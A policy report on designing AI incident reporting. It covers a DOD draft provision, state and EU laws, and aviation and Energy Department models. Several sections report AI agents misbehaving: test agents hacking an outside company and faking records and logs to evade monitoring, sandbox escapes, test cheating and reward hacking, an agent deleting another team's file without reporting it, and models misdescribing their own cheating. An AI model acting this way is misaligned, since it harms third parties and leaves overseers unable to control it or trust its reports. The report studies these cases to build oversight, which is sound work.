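Limb C comes closest to covering departures from prediction, but it would cover a targeting model that became unreliable and not one that suddenly became good at hacking. The separate definition of a "covered AI vulnerability" might help, because it includes a "systemic issue" that could result in unintended behavior. Whether officials read that phrase to include an unexplained capability could depend on how willing they are to report it.

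*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* criticizes the draft's definitions as extremely broad and notes that the draft does not define the harms they cover. It also finds it unclear who would have to report. The draft names no one, and it requires "prompt" reporting to a designated official without setting a number of days. A broad definition matters less if the reports are sorted well afterward, so much would depend on that official.

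The official would sort every incident and vulnerability by the response it needs:

| Level of response | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Department-wide | A coordinated response as the Secretary sees fit, a written corrective action plan, and a check that any fixes in the plan are in place before operational use continues |
| Program | A coordinated response as the Secretary sees fit, such as retesting or limits on deployment |
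| Local | Nothing further |

These levels describe who has to act, which is only loosely related to how serious an event is. A grave failure in a single unusual system could need only a program-level response, while a minor bug in software that everyone uses could need a department-wide one. The required check also applies only to "operational use", so a laboratory that had a dangerous escape during a test could restart the test without the check.

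Section 1501 would create a protected channel for service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors who report in good faith. The department could not retaliate against them "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley Rein warned contractors that this may protect them less than they hope. A company that reported its own model's failure could presumably still lose the contract over the failure itself.

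The congressional defense committees would receive an annual report from 2027 to 2031. It would include the number of reports and how the official categorized them, a summary of trends and corrective actions, and any recommended policy changes. It would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. The section would not require the department to tell the committees about any individual incident, however serious.

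The delay could be long because the draft sets no date within the year for the report. If the department delivered its 2028 report in January, an incident that February might first appear in a report of December 2029, counted only as part of a total. The Gillibrand bill would instead require notice to Congress within 7 days. The two proposals could work together, since annual totals can show patterns that separate notices do not.

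The House Armed Services Committee approved H.R. 8800 by 44 votes to 12 on June 4. The version it reported on June 15, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists the program as section 1502 because a section on data recovery had taken the earlier number. The House passed the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The program almost certainly survived, since the official record of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) as passed by the House cites section 2224b of title 10, which the program's provision would add to federal law.

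The Senate has been slower. Its own bill, S. 4784, failed a procedural vote on July 14, and LegiScan's *US HB8800* (2026) records another motion to take it up on July 27. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the chambers had not yet agreed on a final text. Since fiscal 1977, Congress has enacted this law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began. The House complicated this year's bill further by attaching an election bill to the text it sent to the Senate.

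### State laws and the EU AI Act

Existing laws apply mainly to companies. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and amendments agreed with the governor made it similar to California's law. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices.

| Law | Main triggers | Deadline | Recipient |
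|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
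| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authorities |

All three state laws rely heavily on harm to define a reportable event. Covino and colleagues criticize these laws, including Illinois's SB 315, because serious incidents can fall below their thresholds and reports need be little more than summaries. California's reporting requirements support the second criticism. A company must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model.

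California allows a company to amend its report but does not require it to. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's federal bill would go further on this point. His office describes an initial report followed by supplements as more information becomes available.

Government systems mostly fall outside these laws. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and in general a state cannot regulate a federal agency directly. A company that builds models for the Pentagon is still subject to the California law as a developer, but it could hardly describe a classified incident to a state emergency office. The EU Act covers civilian public bodies, so an incident in a welfare agency's high-risk system can be reportable. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, and it generally excludes research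 and testing before a product reaches the market.

State legislatures don't automatically see individual reports either. California's emergency office and attorney general may forward reports to the Legislature but don't have to. Starting in 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed, which is roughly what section 1501 would give Congress.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

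Covino and colleagues argue that the Hugging Face incident "likely falls below" the reporting thresholds of the three state laws. California's law was in force in July 2026, so it provides the best test. It defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

| California definition | Does the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody reported an injury |
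| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, because no reported damage comes near this |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior | Arguable |

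The IAPS claim holds for the first three definitions. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents' conduct was of this kind, but its consequences were too small to meet those definitions.

The fourth definition requires no injury, and the memo does not discuss it. The agents' faked records and attempts to alter logs look like deception meant to defeat monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether the episode showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. A company could argue in good faith that copying some private code is very far from a billion dollars in damage. A regulator could answer that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without human direction is exactly the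 kind of evidence the law was meant to collect.

The claim is therefore too confident about California, though it is right that the law did not clearly require a report. OpenAI may have filed one. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so the lack of a public report does not show that none was filed. New York's RAISE Act could not have applied in July because it was not yet in force.

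The 2025 text that New York's legislature originally passed would have fitted the break-in much better. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That trigger was closer to a breach of limits than to a threshold of harm. The amendments replaced it with California's approach.

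Article 73 would not have helped, because OpenAI's agents were research systems under test. Article 55 of the same Act is a closer fit. It requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The voluntary code of practice for that duty gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but how far it covers unreleased models is debatable.

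### When misbehavior in a test is an incident

Testers often try to make a model misbehave, for example by tempting it to lie, giving it a weakly guarded password or asking it to escape. If every successful attempt counted as an incident, a good testing team would produce hundreds a month, and its managers would have a reason to prefer gentler tests. But a definition that left out everything that happens in tests would have excluded what the British institute reported in July 2026.

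The best test for an incident is whether the effects of the misbehavior cross the limits set for the test. If they do, it is an incident, even if the testers were trying to provoke that behavior. Otherwise it is a finding, meaning a test result. The attack by the institute's agents on the simulated network was a finding, but it was an incident when one of them submitted malicious code to a real project.

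The model's beliefs do not affect the classification. Mythos 5 often believed its targets were simulated, but the maintainer was a real person. Its attacks in the later reconstruction were findings, though very worrying ones, because the people there were simulated.

Escape tests are the hardest to classify because the model is supposed to try to cross a boundary. Covino and colleagues mention an earlier case in which Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, broke out of its sandbox (a sealed testing environment) after a simulated user told it to, but did not go on to hack any third party. Testers can handle such cases by setting two limits in advance. The model may try to break the inner limit, and the program records a break as a finding. The model must not break the outer limit, and if it does, the program treats the break as an incident. If the test plan named no outer limit, the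 program should treat any contact with a real outside system as an incident.

The definition should also distinguish decoy logs and monitors from real ones. If a model alters a decoy log planted to tempt it, that is a finding, but if it alters the real record of the test, that is an incident, because the testers can no longer be sure what else happened.

California's exception is less precise. It excludes deception in "the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which a company could stretch to cover anything that happens during such a test. Section 1501 covers testing but makes no exception for it. Read literally, limb B would count every test in which a tester talked a model past its guardrails as an incident. The Pentagon would need guidance to keep these tests out of the totals it sent to Congress. Otherwise, the committees could not tell whether a high total reflected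 more danger or more thorough testing.

A test that goes as planned and crosses no limit can still produce a reportable finding because of what it reveals about another system. Suppose testers working in a sealed network show that a model can switch off a monitoring tool, and the army relies on that tool to supervise the same model in the field. The safety case for the deployed system may now be wrong, and under a rule like the Energy Department's, the army would have to report that at once.

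## Getting staff and monitoring systems to report what they see

Even with a good definition of a reportable event, a legislature won't hear about one unless someone in the program notices it and reports it. The program therefore needs both good monitoring and job protection, so that engineers aren't afraid to report what the monitoring finds. Aviation has worked for half a century on getting people to admit what they saw.

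### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place, narrowly missed the mountain and landed. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots, and that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

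The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting program the next year. But it also punishes pilots who break its rules, and it recognized that this would discourage them from trusting the program, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how it works:

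1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report. One strip of the form holds the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff screen the report for crimes and accidents. They pass these to the responsible agencies with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the sender and keeps no copy.
4. An analyst deletes anything else that could identify the sender or other people in the report.
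5. NASA promptly alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

The returned strip proves that the sender filed a report, and NASA then has no name to disclose. The FAA says NASA has never had a confidentiality breach in the system.

The FAA does not ask for these reports and may not use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It may still learn of a violation in some other way, such as from a controller, and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. Even then, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

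- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it

People use the system heavily. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety group for charter operators, puts the average for early 2025 at about 11,000 reports a month. In February 2026 the system received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. In 50 years, NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. These figures show that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if it is safe to do so. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents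 the reports prevented.

A government AI program could not copy all of aviation's reporting system. Deleting names from reports protects pilots because thousands of crews fly similar approaches. If only six people knew about a classified test, a description of what went wrong would probably identify whoever reported it. The office receiving the reports would also need staff with security clearances, and it should have no say over the program's budget or promotions.

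The division between accidents and everything else would transfer better to AI programs. NASA asks people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, and other rules make accident reports compulsory. An AI program could likewise require incidents to be reported and run a voluntary, confidential channel for near misses and anomalies that don't have to be reported.

### Near misses that look like successes

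People may also fail to report a near miss because they see it as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. In one version of the story the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in the third it escaped failure only by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the one whose mission failed.

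Other experiments in the paper tested what people do next. In one, participants had to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover on through bad weather. A severe sandstorm was 95 percent likely, and such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data but gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Three quarters of the people who knew the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others. Dillon and Tinsley published these figures for a wider audience in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), a *Harvard Business Review* article written with their colleague Peter Madsen.

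That choice could be rational, since surviving several storms is some evidence that storms are less dangerous than the data suggest. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation did not fit well, because people with the near-miss information felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

These decisions were hypothetical, and nobody's career depended on them, but the same reaction is easy to imagine in an AI laboratory. When OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the alert in June 2026, no outside company had yet suffered damage.

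*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) includes the abstract of a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. They found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A reporting form could therefore include questions about what stopped the event from being worse and whether the same thing would do so again.

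Madsen and colleagues studied records of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. According to Design World, they found that people recognized more near misses when leaders stressed the project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency.

Staff who recognize a near miss may not report it. *Resilience vs vulnerability* (Jung, 2021) examined reporting in radiation oncology, where a mistake can give a patient the wrong dose. Whether staff felt safe to speak up had a stronger effect on reporting when the near miss had come closer to harming someone. Staff who are afraid to speak up may therefore still report trivial events but hide the ones a legislature would most want to know about.

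### Whether organizations learn from accidents

Sociologists and political scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether organizations that run dangerous technology can learn reliably from their own mistakes. Charles Perrow took the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that failures combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to the next. The people running such a system often cannot tell what is happening until it is too late.

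Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but the crew at Three Mile Island never received the warning.

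Staff may also conceal incidents deliberately. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of the US nuclear forces and found many close calls that were little known outside the military. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. This broke the safety rules, and someone altered the evidence when investigators looked into it. Sagan argued that such concealment is to be expected because units compete for money and standing and their officers want to avoid blame.

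A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin had meanwhile studied organizations, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and a nuclear power plant, that seemed to do much better than Perrow's theory suggested. They found that staff there worry constantly about small failures and that their superiors reward them for reporting. In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld retell the well-known case of a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent every airborne plane to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony on deck.

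Part of the disagreement is about whether a long run without disaster shows that an organization handles its near misses well or that it has been lucky. The Berkeley group chose organizations with good records and observed them with their permission, which makes hidden failures hard to find. Sagan looked for close calls, so his book provides little evidence of how often the military learned from them. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed good organization could prevent every accident.

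Aviation has several conditions that favor learning, including frequent flights, procedures that change slowly, and many airlines and unions that can compare notes. Perrow thought it also helped that powerful people fly. A classified AI laboratory has few outsiders to compare notes with, replaces its models every few months, and may be under pressure to show quick results. Those conditions are closer to the ones Sagan described, so a legislature probably should not rely on a good reporting culture alone. It would help to send every serious automated alert to someone outside the test team as well as to the team, so that no single group could decide that nothing had happened.

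### Who can notice an AI anomaly

Automated monitors can read far more than people can. In July 2026, AISI described using a language model to read the full records of its tests, including the tested model's reasoning and actions, and flag cheating. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They then ran it on cases of cheating found by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

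NIST ran a similar tool on old test records and had people confirm each successful case of cheating. It cautions that its figures show what the tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model's behavior.

The method used to look for cheating can greatly change how much is found. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark. Models cheated in 37.1 percent of the attempts that passed under ordinary instructions, while NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3 percent of its Cybench logs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because NIST's logs include failed attempts. Cheating raised the average pass rate in the new audit from 26.1 percent to 41.5 percent, so about 15 percent of all attempts passed by cheating, which is still some 50 times NIST's rate. Different models and test setups could explain part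 of the gap, but a legislature that had seen only the lower figure would have had little reason to ask questions.

Monitors can also produce too many alerts. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains misbehavior, and a monitor flags 90 percent of those runs and 2 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 runs, it will flag about 2,090, and only 90 of those will contain misbehavior. Staff who have dismissed 20 false alarms in a row are likely to dismiss the next alert too, even if it is real.

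After its own incident, the British institute added live monitoring of tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Such monitoring can stop an agent before it does damage that a later review of the records could only explain. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

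Staff notice things that nobody programmed a monitor to look for, such as a result that seems too good or a test that finishes too quickly. But they read too slowly to review thousands of long records. Asking the model what it did is a poor substitute for reading them. When the institute questioned five leading models that had cheated in its cyber tests, their answers described the behavior as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

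Outsiders notice some problems that staff and monitoring systems miss. Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and ordinary users complain in public about agents that delete their files or ignore instructions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such complaints from programming sites and forums, and a language model rated 3.4 percent of them as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people who post about a bad experience are not a representative sample of users. Outsiders also need to know where to send reports, so agencies could publish one address for reports of suspicious AI activity and pass each report to whichever program might be running the agent. Outsiders can't see what agents do on a sealed network, so staff and monitoring systems have to catch every problem there.

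### How often agents misbehave

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, publishes some of the most recent comparable rates. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives this example and several of the rates below.

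| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the top and the bottom is not.

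No one can predict from these rates how many incidents a government program will have, because an agency may use a different version of the model and give it different tools, instructions and tasks. Gray Swan also counts every kind of cheating, much of which would be a test finding or a minor anomaly rather than an incident. If an agency ran 10,000 tasks a month, the table's rates would imply 80 to 6,280 cases of cheating a month, a range too wide for a committee to use as a check on the agency's reports.

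How often an agent cheats also depends on what the agents around it do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Even when agents were shown that an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34 percent still cheated. A program that finds one cheating agent should therefore check every agent that could have seen its work. It should also report a chain of copied cheats as one connected event, since reporting 100 separate ones would mislead the committee.

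A low count of reports can mean that few runs went wrong or that the program missed most of those that did. The rate a program observes is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of cases it catches. If 1 percent of runs go wrong and the program catches 90 percent of them, it will observe a rate of 0.9 percent. It will observe the same rate if 10 percent of runs go wrong and it catches 9 percent of them. A committee that sees only the total cannot distinguish these cases, so the program should also report how it looked for problems and what share its monitors are likely to miss.

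### Whether a duty to report makes people look less

Reporting duties could discourage the sharing and testing that reveal problems. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, an analysis of the House proposal, suggests that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if doing so exposes them to broad reporting. Those are the models officials most need to see early. Government staff have a similar incentive to run fewer tests, because they will then find fewer problems and have less to explain to a committee.

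Wiley Rein offers this as something "one can imagine" and gives no example of a company that has held a model back. The worry is still reasonable, especially where companies share models voluntarily and can stop. An incident can also disrupt the work of the people who report it. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after July and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October. The incident caused that pause, not any duty to report it, but a manager elsewhere might conclude that it is safer not to find anything.

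The usual way to encourage reporting is to protect those who report from punishment, and the record of the Aviation Safety Reporting System supports this for individuals. That record is weaker evidence about companies, which can lose contracts as well as licenses. Under H.R. 8800's protection for good-faith reports, a contractor could still lose contracts. Stronger protection would be hard to justify because the Pentagon has to be able to stop buying a model that doesn't work. But the Pentagon could promise to keep trade secrets confidential and to count a prompt report in the company's favor.

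Protecting staff who report problems does little about staff who avoid looking for them. The agency can write a minimum amount of testing and monitoring into contracts and test plans, so that nobody can lower the incident count by skipping tests. It can also use the FAA's wording and count the reporting deadline from the date when a person knew or *should have known* of the event, so that a team that ignored its alerts would gain no extra time.

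The FAA's exclusions are a good guide to the limits of protection. An AI program should not shield anyone who broke a rule on purpose, committed a crime or hid evidence, and filing a report should not let people keep positions they lack the competence for. Protection should also depend on reporting promptly, before someone else does. The FAA has a separate policy for airlines that disclose their own violations. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* describes how Southwest Airlines tried to use that policy after failing to comply with safety orders for its Boeing 737s. Southwest did not qualify because whistleblowers inside the FAA had already told the agency.

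Protection for the reporter should never extend to the event itself. The program must still be free to shut down the test, withdraw the model and investigate. A notice to the oversight committee has to include what the model did, though it can leave out the engineer's name.

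## Sorting events by severity and setting deadlines: the Energy Department's system

Once someone reports an event, the program has to decide how serious it is, whom to tell and how soon. *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017, with minor changes in October 2019), the US Energy Department's Order 232.2A, is a procedure for this that covers the department's nuclear weapons laboratories. The order sets fixed severity levels and deadlines in hours, which most AI proposals lack. But the reports go to the department, not Congress, and in August 2026 the department removed the order from at least one laboratory's contract.

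The order is meant to alert department officials to events that could harm workers, the public, the environment, the department's missions or its credibility, and to help sites learn from each other's mistakes. It calls such an event an "occurrence", a term that includes existing faults that have not yet caused damage, such as an error in a safety calculation. Contractors run the weapons laboratories, so the department writes the reporting duties into their contracts. The contractors must pass these duties on to their subcontractors.

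### Seventy criteria and three levels

The order lists 70 criteria for a reportable event, in ten groups. Each criterion has a fixed level: High, Low or Informational.

| Group | Example | High | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operational emergencies | An emergency across a whole site | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Personnel safety and health | A death at work | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3. Nuclear safety basis | A breach of a technical safety limit | 5 | 3 | 1 |
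| 4. Facility status | A formal shutdown for safety reasons | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Environmental | An oil spill of more than 100 gallons | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 6. Contamination and radiation control | Radioactive material found off the site | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 7. Nuclear explosive safety | Damage that makes a nuclear explosive unsafe | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Packaging and transportation | A road accident involving hazardous cargo | 1 | 3 | 5 |
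| 9. Noncompliance notifications | A written notice from an outside regulator | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10. Management concerns and issues | A near miss to an injury | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 29 | 21 | 20 |

High events include serious harm, rule violations that could have caused harm, and failures that need managers' prompt attention. Low events involve lesser injuries, releases, damage or hazards. Informational events are other concerns that may offer lessons.

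The department weighed these general descriptions when it wrote the criteria, so the person categorizing an event does not have to. For example, contamination outside a controlled area is Low at more than 10 times a set value and High at more than 100 times. If an event meets several criteria, the contractor records all of them and uses the highest level.

None of the 70 criteria mentions software or AI. If an AI agent broke out of a test network at a weapons laboratory, the contractor might report the breakout as a management concern. The contractor might also treat it as a security event, which the order leaves to other channels unless its consequences meet one of the criteria.

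### Why an AI program needs levels

An AI program could easily produce more unexpected events than the whole nuclear complex. Department sites filed 4,027 occurrence reports in fiscal years 2022 to 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026), or about 84 a month. (ORPS is the database that holds the reports.)

A hypothetical AI laboratory that carries out 200,000 agent runs a month, with an anomaly in 1 percent of them, would have 2,000 anomalies a month, about 24 times the number of reports from the entire Energy Department. The laboratory's figures are invented, as are the shares and review times in the table below.

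| Level | Example | Share of anomalies | Events a month | Review hours per event | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Odd but harmless behavior within limits | 90% | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Informational | A result that casts doubt on a safety assumption | 9% | 180 | 0.5 | 90 |
| Low | A breach of limits inside the laboratory | 0.9% | 18 | 3 | 54 |
| High | An agent reaching an outside company's server | 0.1% | 2 | 20 | 40 |
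| Total | | 100% | 2,000 | | 184 |

Under a flat rule, the laboratory would report all 2,000 anomalies, or about 100 a working day. If reviewers spent half an hour on each, they would need 1,000 hours a month, the work of about six people. They would spend one hour in total on the two High events. With severity levels, the laboratory would send 200 reports, which one or two people could review, and they would spend 40 hours on the High events. An oversight committee could receive the High events individually and the rest as monthly totals.

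A flat rule with a high threshold would also limit the number of reports. The laboratory would report only the two High events, but nobody outside it would learn of the other 198, some of which might be early signs of the next High event.

Severity levels create a new risk that someone will rate a serious event too low. If the imaginary laboratory did this with one High event in ten, it would underrate two or three a year. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake with the alert of June 27.

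### Who decides, and by when

The contractor categorizes the event. The Facility Manager, who runs the operation and usually works for the contractor, is responsible for preparing the reports. The first notice goes to the Facility Representative, whom the department assigns to monitor the facility.

| Step | High | Low | Informational | Clock runs from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorization | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | Discovery |
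| First notice | 2 hours | 2 hours | Close of the next business day | Categorization |
| Written report | Close of the second business day | 10 business days | 10 business days | Categorization |
| Final report | 60 calendar days | Same as the written report | Same as the written report | Categorization |
| Department's decision on the final report | 14 calendar days | Local procedures | Local procedures | Final report |

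The department should therefore hear of a High event within four hours of discovery. This deadline is realistic because the contractor doesn't have to explain the cause in the first notice. It reports only what it knows of the category, place, description, time of discovery, effect on operations and any immediate action. Staff must make the facility safe first, and reporting must not interfere with that work.

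A quick categorization will sometimes be wrong. The contractor must change it as new information arrives and send a follow-up notice if the category changes or the situation gets worse. The final High report must include any causes and corrective actions that the contractor has identified. If the Facility Representative rejects the report, the contractor has 21 days to submit a revised version or explain the delay.

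These deadlines are flexible because each one applies "as listed or as soon thereafter as reasonably possible". That wording is sensible for a fire at midnight, but a slow contractor can also use it as an excuse. An AI rule could keep the flexibility and require an explanation for any late report.

The order requires a contractor to file a Low report when it confirms a flaw in its existing safety analysis, and the deadline is counted from that confirmation. The order therefore sets no number of hours for the earlier notice that Part 830 requires when an analysis *may* be inadequate.

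### When the clock should start

Suppose an agent takes over a server on March 1, an engineer sees the alert on March 4, and a manager decides on March 14 that the event is reportable, each at 9:00 a.m. If the law allows 72 hours for a first notice, the due date depends on when the clock starts. The last row shows the Energy Department's two-stage clock for comparison.

| Clock runs from | First notice due | Main weakness |
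|---|---|---|
| The event | March 4, 9:00 a.m. | The deadline passes at the moment of discovery |
| Discovery | March 7, 9:00 a.m. | People can dispute when discovery happened |
| Categorization | March 17, 9:00 a.m. | A manager can delay the report by not deciding |
| Discovery, then categorization (2 hours each) | March 4, 1:00 p.m. | Someone must be on duty who can categorize |

If the deadline is counted from the event, honest staff will miss it whenever detection is slow, and they will have a reason to hide events they discover after it has passed. The report should still include the time of the event so the committee can see how long the program took to notice it. The order's list of items for first notices includes the time of discovery but not the time the event began.

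A reporting deadline that starts when an event is categorized works only if a second deadline limits how long categorization can take. The Energy Department's order sets that limit at two hours from discovery. The state and EU AI laws also count from discovery or awareness but generally allow days rather than hours.

The order's definition of discovery is worth copying. Discovery is when facility staff become aware of an event, and the order specifically excludes the later time when someone decides the event is reportable. Under this definition, OpenAI's reporting period would have started by June 27, not July 19.

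But the definition would not have guaranteed a report. If the on-call staff had decided within two hours that the event was not reportable, no further deadline would have applied. An AI program should therefore keep a written record of each decision not to report, including the reasons and who made it. An alert that nobody reads would not trigger a deadline either, unless the rule included the FAA's "should have known" wording.

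### A burst waste drum in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant stores radioactive waste from nuclear weapons work in underground salt beds near Carlsbad, New Mexico. At 11:14 p.m. on Friday, February 14, 2014, an underground air monitor sounded an alarm. Nobody was underground, and the ventilation system switched to filters, but a small amount of plutonium and americium reached the surface. Managers did not tell workers to shelter in place until the next morning, about ten hours after the alarm.

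An earlier version of the order applied at the time, but under the deadlines in 232.2A, the contractor would have had to categorize the release by 1:14 a.m. and notify the Facility Representative by 3:14 a.m., assuming staff became aware of it when the alarm sounded. Energy Department investigators later found weaknesses in how the contractor categorized emergencies. Short deadlines do little if categorization is poor, because every later step depends on it.

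The final report would have been due by April 16, 2014. The investigators published their first findings that month, covering the release and the response, but did not report the cause until April 2015. A drum from Los Alamos National Laboratory had burst because the nitrate salts and wheat-based cat litter packed inside it reacted with each other. The department had to correct waste packing at Los Alamos as well as safety at the plant, which resumed putting waste underground in January 2017.

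A 60-day final report would therefore not really have been final. An AI investigation can also take longer than 60 days, as the British institute's did. A better rule would require a report at 60 days and then updates at fixed intervals until investigators establish the cause and someone checks that the corrections work.

### Near misses, repeated events and management concerns

Under the order, an event is a near miss only if something unexpected physically happens and chance is the main reason that nobody suffered a reportable injury. A contractor reports a near miss if a falling tool misses a worker by luck, but not if a guardrail catches the tool, because the guardrail, not chance, prevented the injury.

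This definition would work poorly for AI. If a firewall stops an agent that tries to leave its test network, the agent has still shown what it will attempt, and the next model might get through. An AI rule should cover serious attempts that a barrier stopped, at least when the safety case assumed that the model would not try or could not come close to succeeding.

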